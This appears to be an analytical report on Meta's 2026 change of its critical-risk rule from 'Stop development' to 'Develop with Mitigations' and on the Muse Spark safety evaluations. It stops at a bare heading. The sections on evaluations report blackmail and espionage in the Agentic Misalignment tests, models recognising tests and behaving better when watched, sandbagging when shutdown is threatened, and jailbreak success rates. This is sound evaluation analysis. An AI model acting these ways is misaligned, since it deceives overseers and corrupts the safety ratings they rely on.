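# Meta's change from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical-risk AI models

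## Meta's framework, its risk tiers and the dates of its versions

In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for AI models that could help cause a catastrophe. In the first version of its policy, the Frontier AI Framework (the 2025 framework), Meta (2025) said it would stop developing a model if the risk reached the critical level and no safeguard could bring it down. The change log at the end of the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (the 2026 framework), lists this change as "Critical threshold changed from 'Stop' to 'Develop with Mitigations.'"

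Both texts are frontier safety frameworks, also called frontier AI safety policies, among other names. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In such a document, a developer writes down, before it has a dangerous model, which severe harms it will test for, what test results would count as too risky, and what it will do if a model produces them. It decides this early because a company about to launch a model, with the money spent and rivals close behind, is badly placed to set limits calmly. Companies began to publish such policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

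### What Meta signed in Seoul

Meta wrote its policy to fulfill a voluntary commitment it made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Meta and fifteen other companies agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the outside standard closest to the rule that Meta later changed. Under it, a company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company then explains how it will keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the risk left after mitigation would stay below the threshold. Signatories also commit, "in the extreme", "not to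 develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

That limit applies to development as well as deployment, so a company does not satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model in-house. But the company itself decides nearly everything that would trigger the limit. It sets the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether its mitigations work. The signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish updates that explain their reasons. A revision like Meta's is therefore permissible in principle if the new policy still has a point at which work on a model ends and Meta explains the change.

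### From a catastrophic outcome to a tier

Meta's framework works backwards from the disasters it aims to prevent, which Meta calls an outcomes-led approach. Many other developers set capability thresholds, so a model that can do a certain thing triggers a certain response. Every policy that METR studied in August 2024, before Meta had one, used such thresholds. Meta argued in 2025 that capabilities will keep changing while the outcomes worth preventing tend to stay the same, and that a capability alone is a poor measure of harm because people can use it for good or ill.

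An outcome has to meet four criteria before Meta includes it:

- It must be plausible, in the sense that Meta can trace a causal pathway to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way.
- It must be catastrophic, which Meta defines as large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- It must be "net new", so that nobody could already bring it about by existing means.
- Its effects must be either immediate or beyond remedy.

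The policy excludes harms that build up slowly or could be partly repaired, which Meta says it handles through other processes. For the third criterion, the 2025 version used "existing tools and resources" as the point of comparison, while the 2026 version uses a world without access to general-purpose AI. This change seems to make the policy stricter, because under the 2025 wording an outcome that a competitor's model had already made possible might no longer have counted as new.

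One of Meta's cybersecurity outcomes, labelled Cyber 2, illustrates the rest of the method. In the 2026 text, the catastrophic outcome is that an AI system automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta's staff, with outside experts where Meta thinks it appropriate, turn this into a threat scenario, a course of events that may be enough to produce the outcome. In this scenario, the system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so at much lower cost or in much less time than anyone could without frontier AI. From the scenario, Meta works out the enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need to do what the scenario describes. Meta's example for Cyber 2 is the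 ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities reliably in complex, real-world code.

Meta then evaluates the model. In 2025 it set no pass marks, saying that the science did not yet support fixed metrics, and left the judgement to expert deliberation. The 2026 framework gives some numbers as examples. The model first attempts simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Meta measures the likelihood that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the score is below 75 per cent in every category of challenge, testing can end there and the model goes into the lowest tier. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk, holds back deployment and moves on to more realistic tests. (One line in Meta's list of these steps reverses the comparison, but the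 lines after it make the order clear.) For Cyber 2, working code for an agent that exploits a critical vulnerability in a popular, real code base would confirm the high rating.

Meta typically runs these tests on a version of the model without safeguards to get an upper bound on the risk. Based on the results, two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the model to one of three tiers, which Meta calls risk thresholds. A model is critical if deploying it could enable a threat scenario that would otherwise be out of reach and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Since 2026, a model is also critical if continued development alone could contribute substantially to such a scenario. A model is high-risk if deploying it could give substantial help towards a threat scenario, and moderate (since 2026, "moderate or lower") if deploying it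 could not give such help.

Each tier has a headline measure, and Meta changed all three:

| Tier | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with Mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (or lower) | Release | Deploy |

The headline wording exaggerates how much the rule for high-risk models changed. In 2025 the rule was "Do not release", but Meta also told its teams to reduce such a model's risk to moderate levels, so it could presumably have released the model once they had done so. The 2026 text explicitly allows this. It also lowers the main threshold for treating a model as dangerous, from "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome) to "substantially contribute" to it (being a material factor).

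### The first version and how the press read it

Meta dates the first version of its framework to 3 February 2025. In the accompanying post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta linked the framework to its Seoul commitment and opened with a paragraph arguing for open-source AI, which it called essential to America's position in technology and national security. The framework covered two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons.

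No separate version 1.0 of Meta's framework has been found, so it is unknown whether one existed or how it differed from version 1.1. The copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI governance documents, is labelled "Version 1.1" and dated 3 February 2025, and in it Meta describes the text as the "first iteration" of the framework. Meta's own change log has a single entry for that date, "Initial version", with no number. Meta counts the 2026 framework as the second iteration, which suggests that any changes from 1.0 to 1.1 were minor.

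Journalists treated the document as a promise of restraint but disagreed about how firm it was. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Meta quer evitar desenvolver IA de alto risco, aponta relatório interno* said Meta would not build systems that posed a critical risk. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* was closer to this reading than to that of ITdaily's *Meta introduces Frontier AI Framework for safer AI development*, which said Meta had announced that it "may stop" risky systems. Meta wrote "we will stop development", which is firmer than "may" but narrower than Exame's version, because it applied only to a model that had reached the critical threshold and whose risk Meta could not mitigate.

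Policy groups had mixed reactions. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments but criticised the framework's contents. The group wrote that Meta had considered only misuse by people, even though experts expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to be one of the year's main trends. It also found the meaning of "uniquely" unclear. The 2026 framework at least partly addresses both complaints.

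### April 2026 and after

The change log dates version 2.0 to 7 April 2026. Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the original. The post also introduced a safety report on Muse Spark, which Meta unveiled the same day and which was the first model it assessed publicly under the new rules. The post did not mention the removal of "Stop", which appears only on the last page of the framework. Muse Spark was also Meta's first model since Alexandr Wang's arrival, according to Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Wang is Meta's chief AI officer, one of the two roles that decide on tiers and deployment under the 2026 framework.

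The other changes in version 2 mostly add duties. Meta added a third risk domain, loss of control, meaning that people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It named nuclear and radiological risks and physical autonomy (drone swarms, for instance) as areas for further research. It promised to publish a preparedness report with each closed or open release of a frontier model, covering the test results, the mitigations and the reasons for deployment. It also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, and added protections for employees who report breaches of the policy. Finally, it redefined frontier AI. The 2025 glossary had covered only models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which, read literally, excluded a model that only matched them. A model now qualifies if Meta used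 at least 10^26 computing operations to train it, or if it is likely to be more capable in one of the risk domains than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also qualifies if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

Version 2.0 still appears to be in force as of mid-October 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a later variant of Muse Spark, links to the version 2 file. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, applies the same framework with the same tier names. The "high" and "moderate or lower" tiers also appear in the model card for Muse Wonder, a newer model for AI agents, which Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) described on 13 October.

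Some automated trackers give a different impression. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline*, for example, has entries for August 2026 under the name "Meta Frontier AI Framework". The change it recorded on 19 August consisted of lines about workforce training and partnerships, apparently news headlines from Meta's website, and did not affect the rules for dangerous models. In 2025 Meta had said only that it expected to update its policy at some point, and it did so fourteen months later. The 2026 framework sets a twelve-month deadline, so the next update is due by April 2027.

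## What changed in the wording of the critical tier

Both versions set out the critical tier in section 3.3, which has a table of the three tiers and text explaining it. The table and the text do not fully agree in either version, so a few of the answers below depend on which one Meta would follow.

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment |
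| What Meta must then do | Pause development, try to mitigate, and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If there are none, do no further development until it has identified adequate mitigations | Deploy only if validated mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Develop only if risks are within "acceptable levels" (table), or only if validated safeguards bring them down to moderate or lower (text) |
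| How Meta secures the model | Access for a small number of experts only, plus protections against hacking and theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | Heightened access controls on the model's weights, as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |

### Two routes into the tier

In 2025 a model could become critical only because of what would happen once Meta deployed it. The glossary required Meta to find that a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that test would exclude almost any model if a rival company already offered an equally capable one, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead.

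Meta kept the deployment route in 2026 but made it somewhat easier to meet. It deleted the words about "this particular model" from the glossary. In the table, it changed the test from whether deployment "would" uniquely enable a scenario to whether it "could". The text under the table still uses "would", so the change to "could" may not be deliberate. Meta also added that a model can count as unmitigable because it brings new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot estimate with current methods.

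The development route is new. A model is now critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to any threat scenario, for example during training or while engineers build scaffolding around it (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The model does not have to be essential to the scenario, and Meta does not have to find that the risk cannot be mitigated. The second point is clear only from the text, because the table combines both routes in one sentence. In its section on chemical and biological risks, Meta mentions three ways a model could do harm before full deployment: someone steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), someone inside the company uses the model, or the model acts autonomously.

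Meta's change log is a poor guide to the change in wording. It describes "substantially contribute to" as having replaced "uniquely enable" as the "primary standard" for both the high and critical tiers. But a model that is dangerous only once deployed must still uniquely enable a scenario to count as critical. If it is only a material factor, it stays in the high tier however hard the risk is to mitigate. And the 2025 definition of the high tier required "significant uplift", so that tier had no "uniquely enable" standard to replace.

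The boundary between high and critical risk is also less clear than it was. If deploying a model could substantially contribute to a cyberattack, someone who stole its weights during training could presumably use it for the same attack, without any safeguards. On a strict reading, then, nearly every high-risk model is also critical. Meta does not seem to read its rule this way. In its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta could not rule out that the model's capabilities were high-risk in two domains, yet it did not treat the model as critical. The framework has no general test for when the danger during development is large enough to make a model critical. For loss of control, Meta says only that it will separate high from critical through more threat modelling and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

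### What "Stop development" required

Readers who knew the 2025 rule from summaries mostly knew its headline. In a table of companies' frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, Meta's top tier appears as "Critical (stop development)". The instructions under the headline were more conditional. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would "pause development" and go through four steps:

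- **Step a:** put mitigations in place to reduce the risk to moderate levels, "to the extent possible".
- **Step b:** run a threat-modelling exercise to see whether anything else still prevents the catastrophe.
- **Step c:** if other barriers exist, add threat scenarios for them to the framework, test the model again and assign it to the appropriate tier.
- **Step d:** if there are no other barriers, keep looking for mitigations, and do not develop the model further until Meta has identified adequate ones.

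Steps b and c follow from Meta's 2025 use of "threat scenario" to mean one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. For example, a model might enable a group of amateurs to complete the laboratory work for a biological weapon while they still had no way to obtain the materials. Meta would then write a new scenario about obtaining materials. If the model did not help much with that, Meta could move it, unchanged, to the high tier under the revised framework and resume development.

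A test that covers one part of a long path will sometimes give a false alarm, and it makes sense to check for that before abandoning an expensive model. The rule would still have been safer with an independent check, because Meta would be looking for barriers when it already had a model it wanted to finish.

Only step d could have produced a lasting halt, and even that would have ended once Meta had "identified" adequate mitigations, even if it had not installed or tested them. The glossary's definition of development includes fine-tuning and evaluating a model as well as training it. The halt could not have covered all of these, because fine-tuning was the first mitigation technique on Meta's list and step c called for new evaluations. "Stop" seems to have meant that Meta would not make the model more capable until it had found adequate mitigations or moved the model to another tier.

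### What "Develop with Mitigations" requires

Meta deleted all four steps and the pause in 2026. It also cut the promise to "stop development" from the introduction but left the rest of that sentence almost unchanged. The sentence still describes a model whose risk Meta cannot mitigate, but now refers to a measure called "Develop with Mitigations".

The table has separate conditions for deployment and development. Meta may deploy a critical model only if it has defined, implemented and validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It may continue development only if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", a phrase the glossary does not define. Because these adjacent conditions are worded differently, a reader would naturally assume that the standard for development is different, and probably laxer.

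The text under the table has no such gap. It says Meta will continue development only if its risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. A model in the moderate tier must be unable to contribute substantially to any threat scenario "across plausible deployment and development scenarios". Read literally, this condition bars Meta from training a critical model any further until the model is also safe to deploy. That is stricter than the 2025 rule, under which Meta only had to identify adequate mitigations.

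The difference matters most for a model that is too dangerous to release but sits on well-protected servers. Under the table, Meta could judge the risk of further training acceptable and continue, which the text would not allow. The stricter reading has more support, since the change log also refers to reducing risk to moderate or lower at every tier. But Meta cites the table in the introduction when it says which measures it will take.

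Meta also says that the security a critical model needs, including tight limits on who can reach the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more people to work with the model. This comes close to saying that work on a critical model has to stop, at least for a while. Meta does not say when the restrictions end. If they last for as long as the model is critical, and the tier reflects the risk before mitigation, then no safeguard could lift them. More plausibly, they end once Meta has validated its safeguards. In that case, Meta would lock down the model, halt active development, add safeguards, test them and resume, which is much like the 2025 procedure without the search for other barriers. However, readers have to infer this sequence, and the headline suggests something else.

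### Who can reach the model

The security wording became looser. In 2025 Meta limited access to the model itself to "a small number of experts." The 2026 table mentions heightened controls on access to the weights, which need not prevent a larger group of employees from using the model through an internal tool. The 2026 version also no longer specifies a small number of people, although the text still refers to strictly limiting access to the weights.

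The third change is to the scope of a caveat that appears in both versions, "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". In 2025 it most naturally applied only to the protections against hacking and theft, so the limit on access was unconditional. In 2026 it also applies to the access controls. Meta could therefore argue that an access control was too costly for the business, even for a model in its most dangerous category.

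Neither version has this caveat at the high tier, which is odd because the risk there is lower. In 2025 Meta limited access to a high-risk model to "a core research team", with protections against hacking and theft. It now promises heightened access controls and security protections, with no exception for cost. This is probably careless drafting, but as written, Meta can economise more on security for a critical model than for a high-risk one.

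### The parallel change at the high tier

Meta revised the high tier in much the same way. It dropped the flat ban on release and kept the instruction to reduce the model's risk to moderate levels with mitigations. It also added a requirement to validate those mitigations before deploying the model.

The bar for entering the tier probably moved little. "Significant uplift" meant that a model significantly improved performance on key tasks in a threat scenario, which is hard to distinguish from being a material factor in it. Meta made a more useful change by closing a gap in the 2025 table, which had no tier for a model that uniquely enabled a scenario but whose risk Meta could mitigate. The critical tier covered only risks that Meta could not mitigate, and the high-risk tier excluded models that enabled a scenario. In 2026 such a model is at least high-risk.

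### Two invented models

Suppose Meta is halfway through training a coding model that is very good at finding software flaws, and thinks theft during training is a realistic danger. Criminals who stole the weights could find critical zero-day vulnerabilities far more cheaply than before, but with enough time and money they could manage without the model. The model is therefore a material factor in the attack, but not an essential one.

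Under the 2025 framework, the coding model is high-risk. Meta cannot release it as it is and has to restrict access to the core research team, but training continues. Under the 2026 framework, the model is critical through the development route, and Meta may continue training only if it meets the new condition. Refusal training would not help much because a thief could train the refusals away, so Meta would have to rely mainly on security. The new rule is stricter for this model unless Meta decides that the danger of theft during training is negligible, in which case the model would be high-risk and training would continue, as in 2025.

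A hypothetical example is a biology model that can guide a few people with little training through making a known biological weapon they could not make without it. In this example, Meta plans to offer the model in a public app and has not built any safeguards for it yet.

In 2025 Meta would have had to pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. It would then have gone through the four steps. Development could have resumed only if filters worked or if Meta found another barrier that the model could not help anyone overcome.

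Under the 2026 rule, the answer depends on whether a risk that Meta has not yet mitigated counts as one it "cannot" mitigate. If Meta expects filters to work, the deployment route does not apply, so the biology model is high-risk and Meta can keep training it while building the filters, as long as it does not deploy it. If Meta concludes that no filter will be good enough, the model is critical and the conditions on development apply. The model is also critical if theft or misuse by staff during development could contribute substantially to an attack, which seems likely for a model like this. The 2026 rule may well lead to the same halt, but only after Meta makes a judgement that the 2025 rule did not require before the pause.

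### A tier for risks that Meta cannot mitigate

The biology model also shows that the critical tier is circular. A model enters it through the deployment route because Meta cannot mitigate its risk, and the measure for that tier is to mitigate the risk. The 2025 version had the same problem, since step a was to mitigate a risk that the table described as unmitigable. But its headline, "Stop development," at least made clear what would happen if mitigation failed.

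There are two sensible ways to read the rule. "Cannot be mitigated" might mean that Meta has no adequate safeguard at present, so development waits until it does. Or the rule might depend on the phrase "in the proposed deployment context". A model whose weights Meta plans to publish may be impossible to make safe, because anyone could remove the safeguards, while the same model behind a filtered app may be manageable. Meta could then take the model out of the critical tier by planning a narrower release. Both versions of the rule allow this, and it is a reasonable response to a model that is dangerous mainly when released openly.

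If Meta meant the words literally, no safeguard could ever meet the condition for further development, and "Develop with Mitigations" would amount to a permanent stop. Meta probably did not intend this.

### Which clauses became stricter

The development route is the most important tightening because it can restrict training before a model is ready to deploy, even if the model is not essential to an attack. Meta also removed the procedure for reclassifying a model by finding other barriers, although it can still revise its threat scenarios when it updates the framework. On the stricter reading, Meta must now also validate mitigations before resuming development; previously it only had to identify them.

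Meta removed the automatic pause, the explicit commitment to stop, and the limit on access to a small number of experts. Whether the rule for continuing development is stricter or looser overall depends on what "acceptable levels" means, which Meta has left open.

Meta's revision looks better when changes are counted across the whole document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and found 81 material changes in Meta's revision: 57 additions, 13 commitments that became stronger and 11 that Meta weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. Excluding additions, 46 per cent of Meta's changes went in the weaker direction, compared with 75 per cent across all twelve revisions in the study. Language models did much of the coding, and nobody but the author coded the changes independently. The count also gives every commitment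 the same weight, so losing the automatic pause counts for no more than losing a minor reporting duty.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account. They could not for 34 of Meta's 81 changes. For another 20, Meta identified the general type of commitment in its change log but not the substance or direction of the change. In the log, Meta discloses the new headline for the critical tier but does not mention the pause, the four steps or the small number of experts.

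## How Meta has applied the mitigation test to its Muse models

Between April and July 2026, Meta published three safety reports on Muse models. In each, it placed the model in the high tier before mitigation and found no critical risk. The reports therefore provide only indirect evidence on "Develop with Mitigations", by showing how Meta applies the same release standard to high-tier models. In both tiers, Meta must have validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower before it releases the model.

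### Three tests with pass marks

The 2026 framework gives example pass marks for three tests. Meta calls them illustrative and says it may revise them.

BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, checks whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons. Its 501 prompts cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, research methods that someone could misuse, and knowledge that could directly help cause a pandemic. Meta requires a refusal or another safe response to at least 80 per cent of prompts, and to at least 40 per cent under a typical set of attacks meant to bypass refusals. Meta may raise these thresholds for a more capable model or a riskier deployment.

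MASK measures how often a model stays honest when pressured to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The pass mark is 40 per cent.

Agentic Misalignment has the model manage email at a simulated company, where the model's goal conflicts with the company's plans or someone is about to replace it. The model can protect its goal or its position only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Meta allows the model to take harmful actions in at most 50 per cent of scenarios.

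The marks for MASK and Agentic Misalignment apply only once a model reaches certain capability checkpoints. One of Meta's examples is usually completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is carrying out a malicious task alongside the user's task without doing the user's task any worse.

The table compares these marks with the scores in three Meta reports. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version that coordinates several agents to reason for longer, and the July report covers Muse Spark 1.1.

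| Test | Example pass mark | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (safe responses) | At least 80% | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| MASK (honesty) | At least 40% | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful actions) | At most 50% | 47.7% | Not in scorecard | 1.1% |

Meta passed most of these tests easily, partly because the pass marks are low. A product could answer about 100 of the 501 BioTIER prompts and still pass, and Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, answered about ten. Contemplating did worse than Muse Spark on both BioTIER and MASK but still passed both by a wide margin. Even Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least honest of the three rival models in the April comparison, passed MASK with 44.1 per cent.

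The 80 per cent mark on BioTIER is a somewhat demanding standard, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fell short of it in Meta's tests. But the comparison slightly favours Meta, because it tested its own complete product and tested the rival models without any extra safeguards that their makers add to consumer apps.

Muse Spark came close to failing the Agentic Misalignment test. Its score was 2.3 points below the 50 per cent limit, and Meta's confidence interval runs from about 43 to 52.5 per cent, so the true rate may be over the limit. The test is artificial, as Meta points out, because it is designed to give the model no ethical way to keep its goal. Even so, it is hard to see the purpose of a 50 per cent limit when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions. Meta dated the framework one day before it launched Muse Spark, so it presumably had some idea of the model's score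 when it chose the limit.

It is also unclear whether the limit applied to Muse Spark. The model did not meet the checkpoint for hidden tasks, because its success rate on the main task fell from 81.7 to 49.2 per cent when it also had a secret side task. It seems to have met a different checkpoint in the framework, the ability to do worse on chosen tests when told to. When instructed, it scored about 32 points lower on chemical and biological questions and less than one point lower on general knowledge. But Meta does not name this checkpoint among its examples of what triggers the limit.

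Meta's explanation was that the risk was "not yet applicable" because Muse Spark does not work as an autonomous agent in Meta AI. This seems to conflict with the framework, in which Meta says that loss of control may be about as likely with internal use as with any other kind of deployment.

### Why Muse Spark was high-risk

Meta based the high rating partly on 44 tasks that it developed with the AI company Faculty and outside specialists. Each task represents a bottleneck for someone planning a chemical or biological attack. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and counted an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the available points. The model reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an attack. It had no internet access or other tools, so it might do better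 in practice. Meta's experts also disagreed about how to score some tasks and what score would amount to real help.

An unnamed open-weight model, which anyone can download, did almost as well, with 8, 9 and 12 tasks respectively. This suggests that the old "Stop development" rule would not have halted Muse Spark either, because a model can hardly be uniquely enabling when a free alternative is about as helpful.

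Meta did not fully assess one of its three chemical and biological outcomes, in which a group with extensive resources develops a novel biological weapon. It said Muse Spark might pose similar risks there and postponed the full assessment until a future deployment required one. Waiting for a deployment is defensible for the high tier, which depends on deployment, but less so for the critical tier's development route, because such a group may be better able than most to steal a model's weights.

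### How hard Meta attacked its safeguards

Meta tested BioTIER refusals with five attacks, applying each in the same form to every prompt. Meta AI appears to have refused between 92.6 and 99.2 per cent of the prompts, depending on the attack. But all four systems tested stayed well above the 40 per cent mark, and the lowest of the 20 results was 56.4 per cent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 61.5 per cent of the prompts without any attack, and at least four of the five attacks made it refuse more often, which makes them weak tests. The most likely explanation for the increase is that these attacks are well known and models have learned to recognise them.

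In the framework, Meta says that for products like Meta AI it will assume competent attackers who use state-of-the-art methods, including automated ones. But in April, it deferred testing chemical and biological requests with attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

Meta did try adaptive attacks on requests that break its general content rules. These succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta tested the model without the product's extra safeguards, and the requests were not specifically about weapons, so Meta AI may well have resisted attacks on biology better. The result still shows how much a refusal rate depends on the attacker. In the July report's comparison, attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, down from 25.2 per cent against the original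 model.

Besides relying on refusals, Meta monitors users' behaviour over time and has ways to deter people who keep trying. It withholds the details to avoid weakening these systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot tell how much protection the systems add, and for now the public has to take the "moderate or lower" rating partly on trust.

### A model that suspects a test

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. The model often called a scenario an alignment test, named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation. Apollo warned that this made it difficult to tell whether the model would also behave well when it didn't think it was being tested.

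Meta then compared runs in which Muse Spark mentioned that it might be undergoing a test with runs in which it did not. Meta reported a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, but it directly compared runs in only 10. The other 10 appear to be chemical and biological tests in which the model hardly ever mentioned being tested, so 3 in 10 is the fairer figure.

In all three, the model did better when it suspected it was being tested. For example, on a test of whether it admits that a question cannot be answered, it was right 82 per cent of the time when suspicious and 57 per cent otherwise. Meta cautions that other differences between the runs could explain this, and that a model may suspect a test without saying so.

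Meta's published comparison includes neither MASK nor Agentic Misalignment. Both are public tests, and 17.6 per cent of Muse Spark's samples on public evaluations included a stated suspicion of being tested, compared with 1.0 per cent on Meta's internal ones. When Meta asked directly whether a task was a safety test, the model correctly identified 66 per cent of the loss-of-control tasks and 33 per cent of the chemical and biological ones. The MASK score therefore deserves less trust than the BioTIER score. Meta's monitor found no stated suspicion in the refusal tests it checked, including BioTIER, and some of the product's safeguards work whether or not the model detects a test.

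The fall in Agentic Misalignment from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent is harder to interpret, because a model could score close to zero either by behaving better or by having learned to recognise the test scenarios. The improvement may well be real. In April Meta said it was working to reduce this behaviour before deploying any agents, and the framework says that training teams do not see specific tests used for risk ratings.

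A model might also hide what it can do, which could lead Meta to choose too low a tier. Meta told Muse Spark that its results could affect its future, and in some runs that a strong performance would lead to its shutdown. Its average scores on chemical and biological tests fell by 2 to 4 points without any instruction to do worse, and the drop was significant on two of the six tests. Meta still rated the model high, but a drop of this size could matter more at the ill-defined boundary between high and critical.

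### The cybersecurity rating for Muse Spark 1.1

Muse Spark exceeded the 75 per cent trigger on simple hacking challenges. It then failed all ten attacks that required moving through a network of several machines, and Meta rated its cybersecurity risk as moderate.

Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at the simple challenges, succeeding on 92.9 per cent of first attempts on Cybench, a public set of 40, up from 65.4 per cent. Its success rate on the network attacks was still only 0.5 per cent. Meta nevertheless said it could not rule out a high risk before mitigation. For network attacks, at least, this looks more cautious than the framework's example, which requires reliable success on realistic challenges. Meta was also about to offer the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools, and based its assessment on that riskier use.

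The framework has no example pass mark for refusing to help with cyberattacks, so Meta had no published standard to meet and had to decide what was enough. Muse Spark 1.1 did well in Meta's tests. Attempts to misuse it for hacking through chat succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 to 42.5 per cent for three rivals. On requests that could lead to a catastrophe, the rate was 3.9 per cent, slightly worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.1 per cent.

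### Risks before release

Meta's strongest results come from finished products, so they provide little evidence about the danger a model poses during development. The April BioTIER score is for Meta AI with its filters and product instructions in place, but a thief who copied the weights would get none of the filters. Some Meta staff can also use versions that never had the usual safety training, including the one Meta used for the weapons tasks.

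Meta left this kind of attacker out of its April assessment. It assumed that users would have no access to the weights, so it did not test what someone could do by retraining the model for harmful purposes. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot, but not for a critical-risk model being developed under "Develop with Mitigations".

Meta appears to have taken some care during development. It tested versions of Muse Spark at regular intervals during training, and it switched on the chemical and biological safeguards before giving early versions to a small share of users. It ran the weapons tasks on isolated computers that only authorised staff could use. Meta says it keeps an inventory of every copy of the weights, limits access to them and watches for theft or tampering. It gives no results from any test of these protections, although for a critical model such results would matter more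 than a refusal rate.

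## Meta's reasons, the critics and what binds the company

### What Meta has said

Meta does not appear to have explained why it removed "Stop development". In the framework, Meta promises that each update will include "a justification for the modification", recorded in the change log. But in the April 2026 entry, Meta gives no reason for the change and states only that work at every tier can now proceed once it has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

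Meta's announcement of 8 April 2026 also does not explain the change to the critical tier, which is mainly about development. In it, Meta argued that advanced models need an approach to safety that "scales with the technology", and said the new version covered more types of risk and strengthened its deployment decisions.

Meta's leaders have since talked publicly about safety, but apparently not about this change. In September 2026, during an industry argument over whether to slow AI development, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace it needs to train its models safely, according to *Mark Zuckerberg critica apelos para desacelerar desenvolvimento da IA* (2026). He argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so a lab that neglects alignment (making models act as people intend) will fall behind. He added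 that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm.

This may be close to Meta's real reason for preferring a flexible rule, but that is an inference. The market argument works best for faults that customers notice. It works less well for biological attacks, because an attacker wants a model that follows instructions, and for models still in training, which have no customers yet. Liability could deter Meta in both cases, but courts mostly award damages after the harm has happened, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

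As an example, Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Such a delay is expensive, so it is some evidence of Meta's commitment to safety. But he was describing a delayed release, not a halt in development.

Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that labs should have "a strong governance framework across training and deployment", including external evaluators and independent oversight of the safety criteria for launches. Meta promises less in its own framework, under which outside experts take part "where appropriate" and Meta's executives decide on launches.

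### The best case for the new rule

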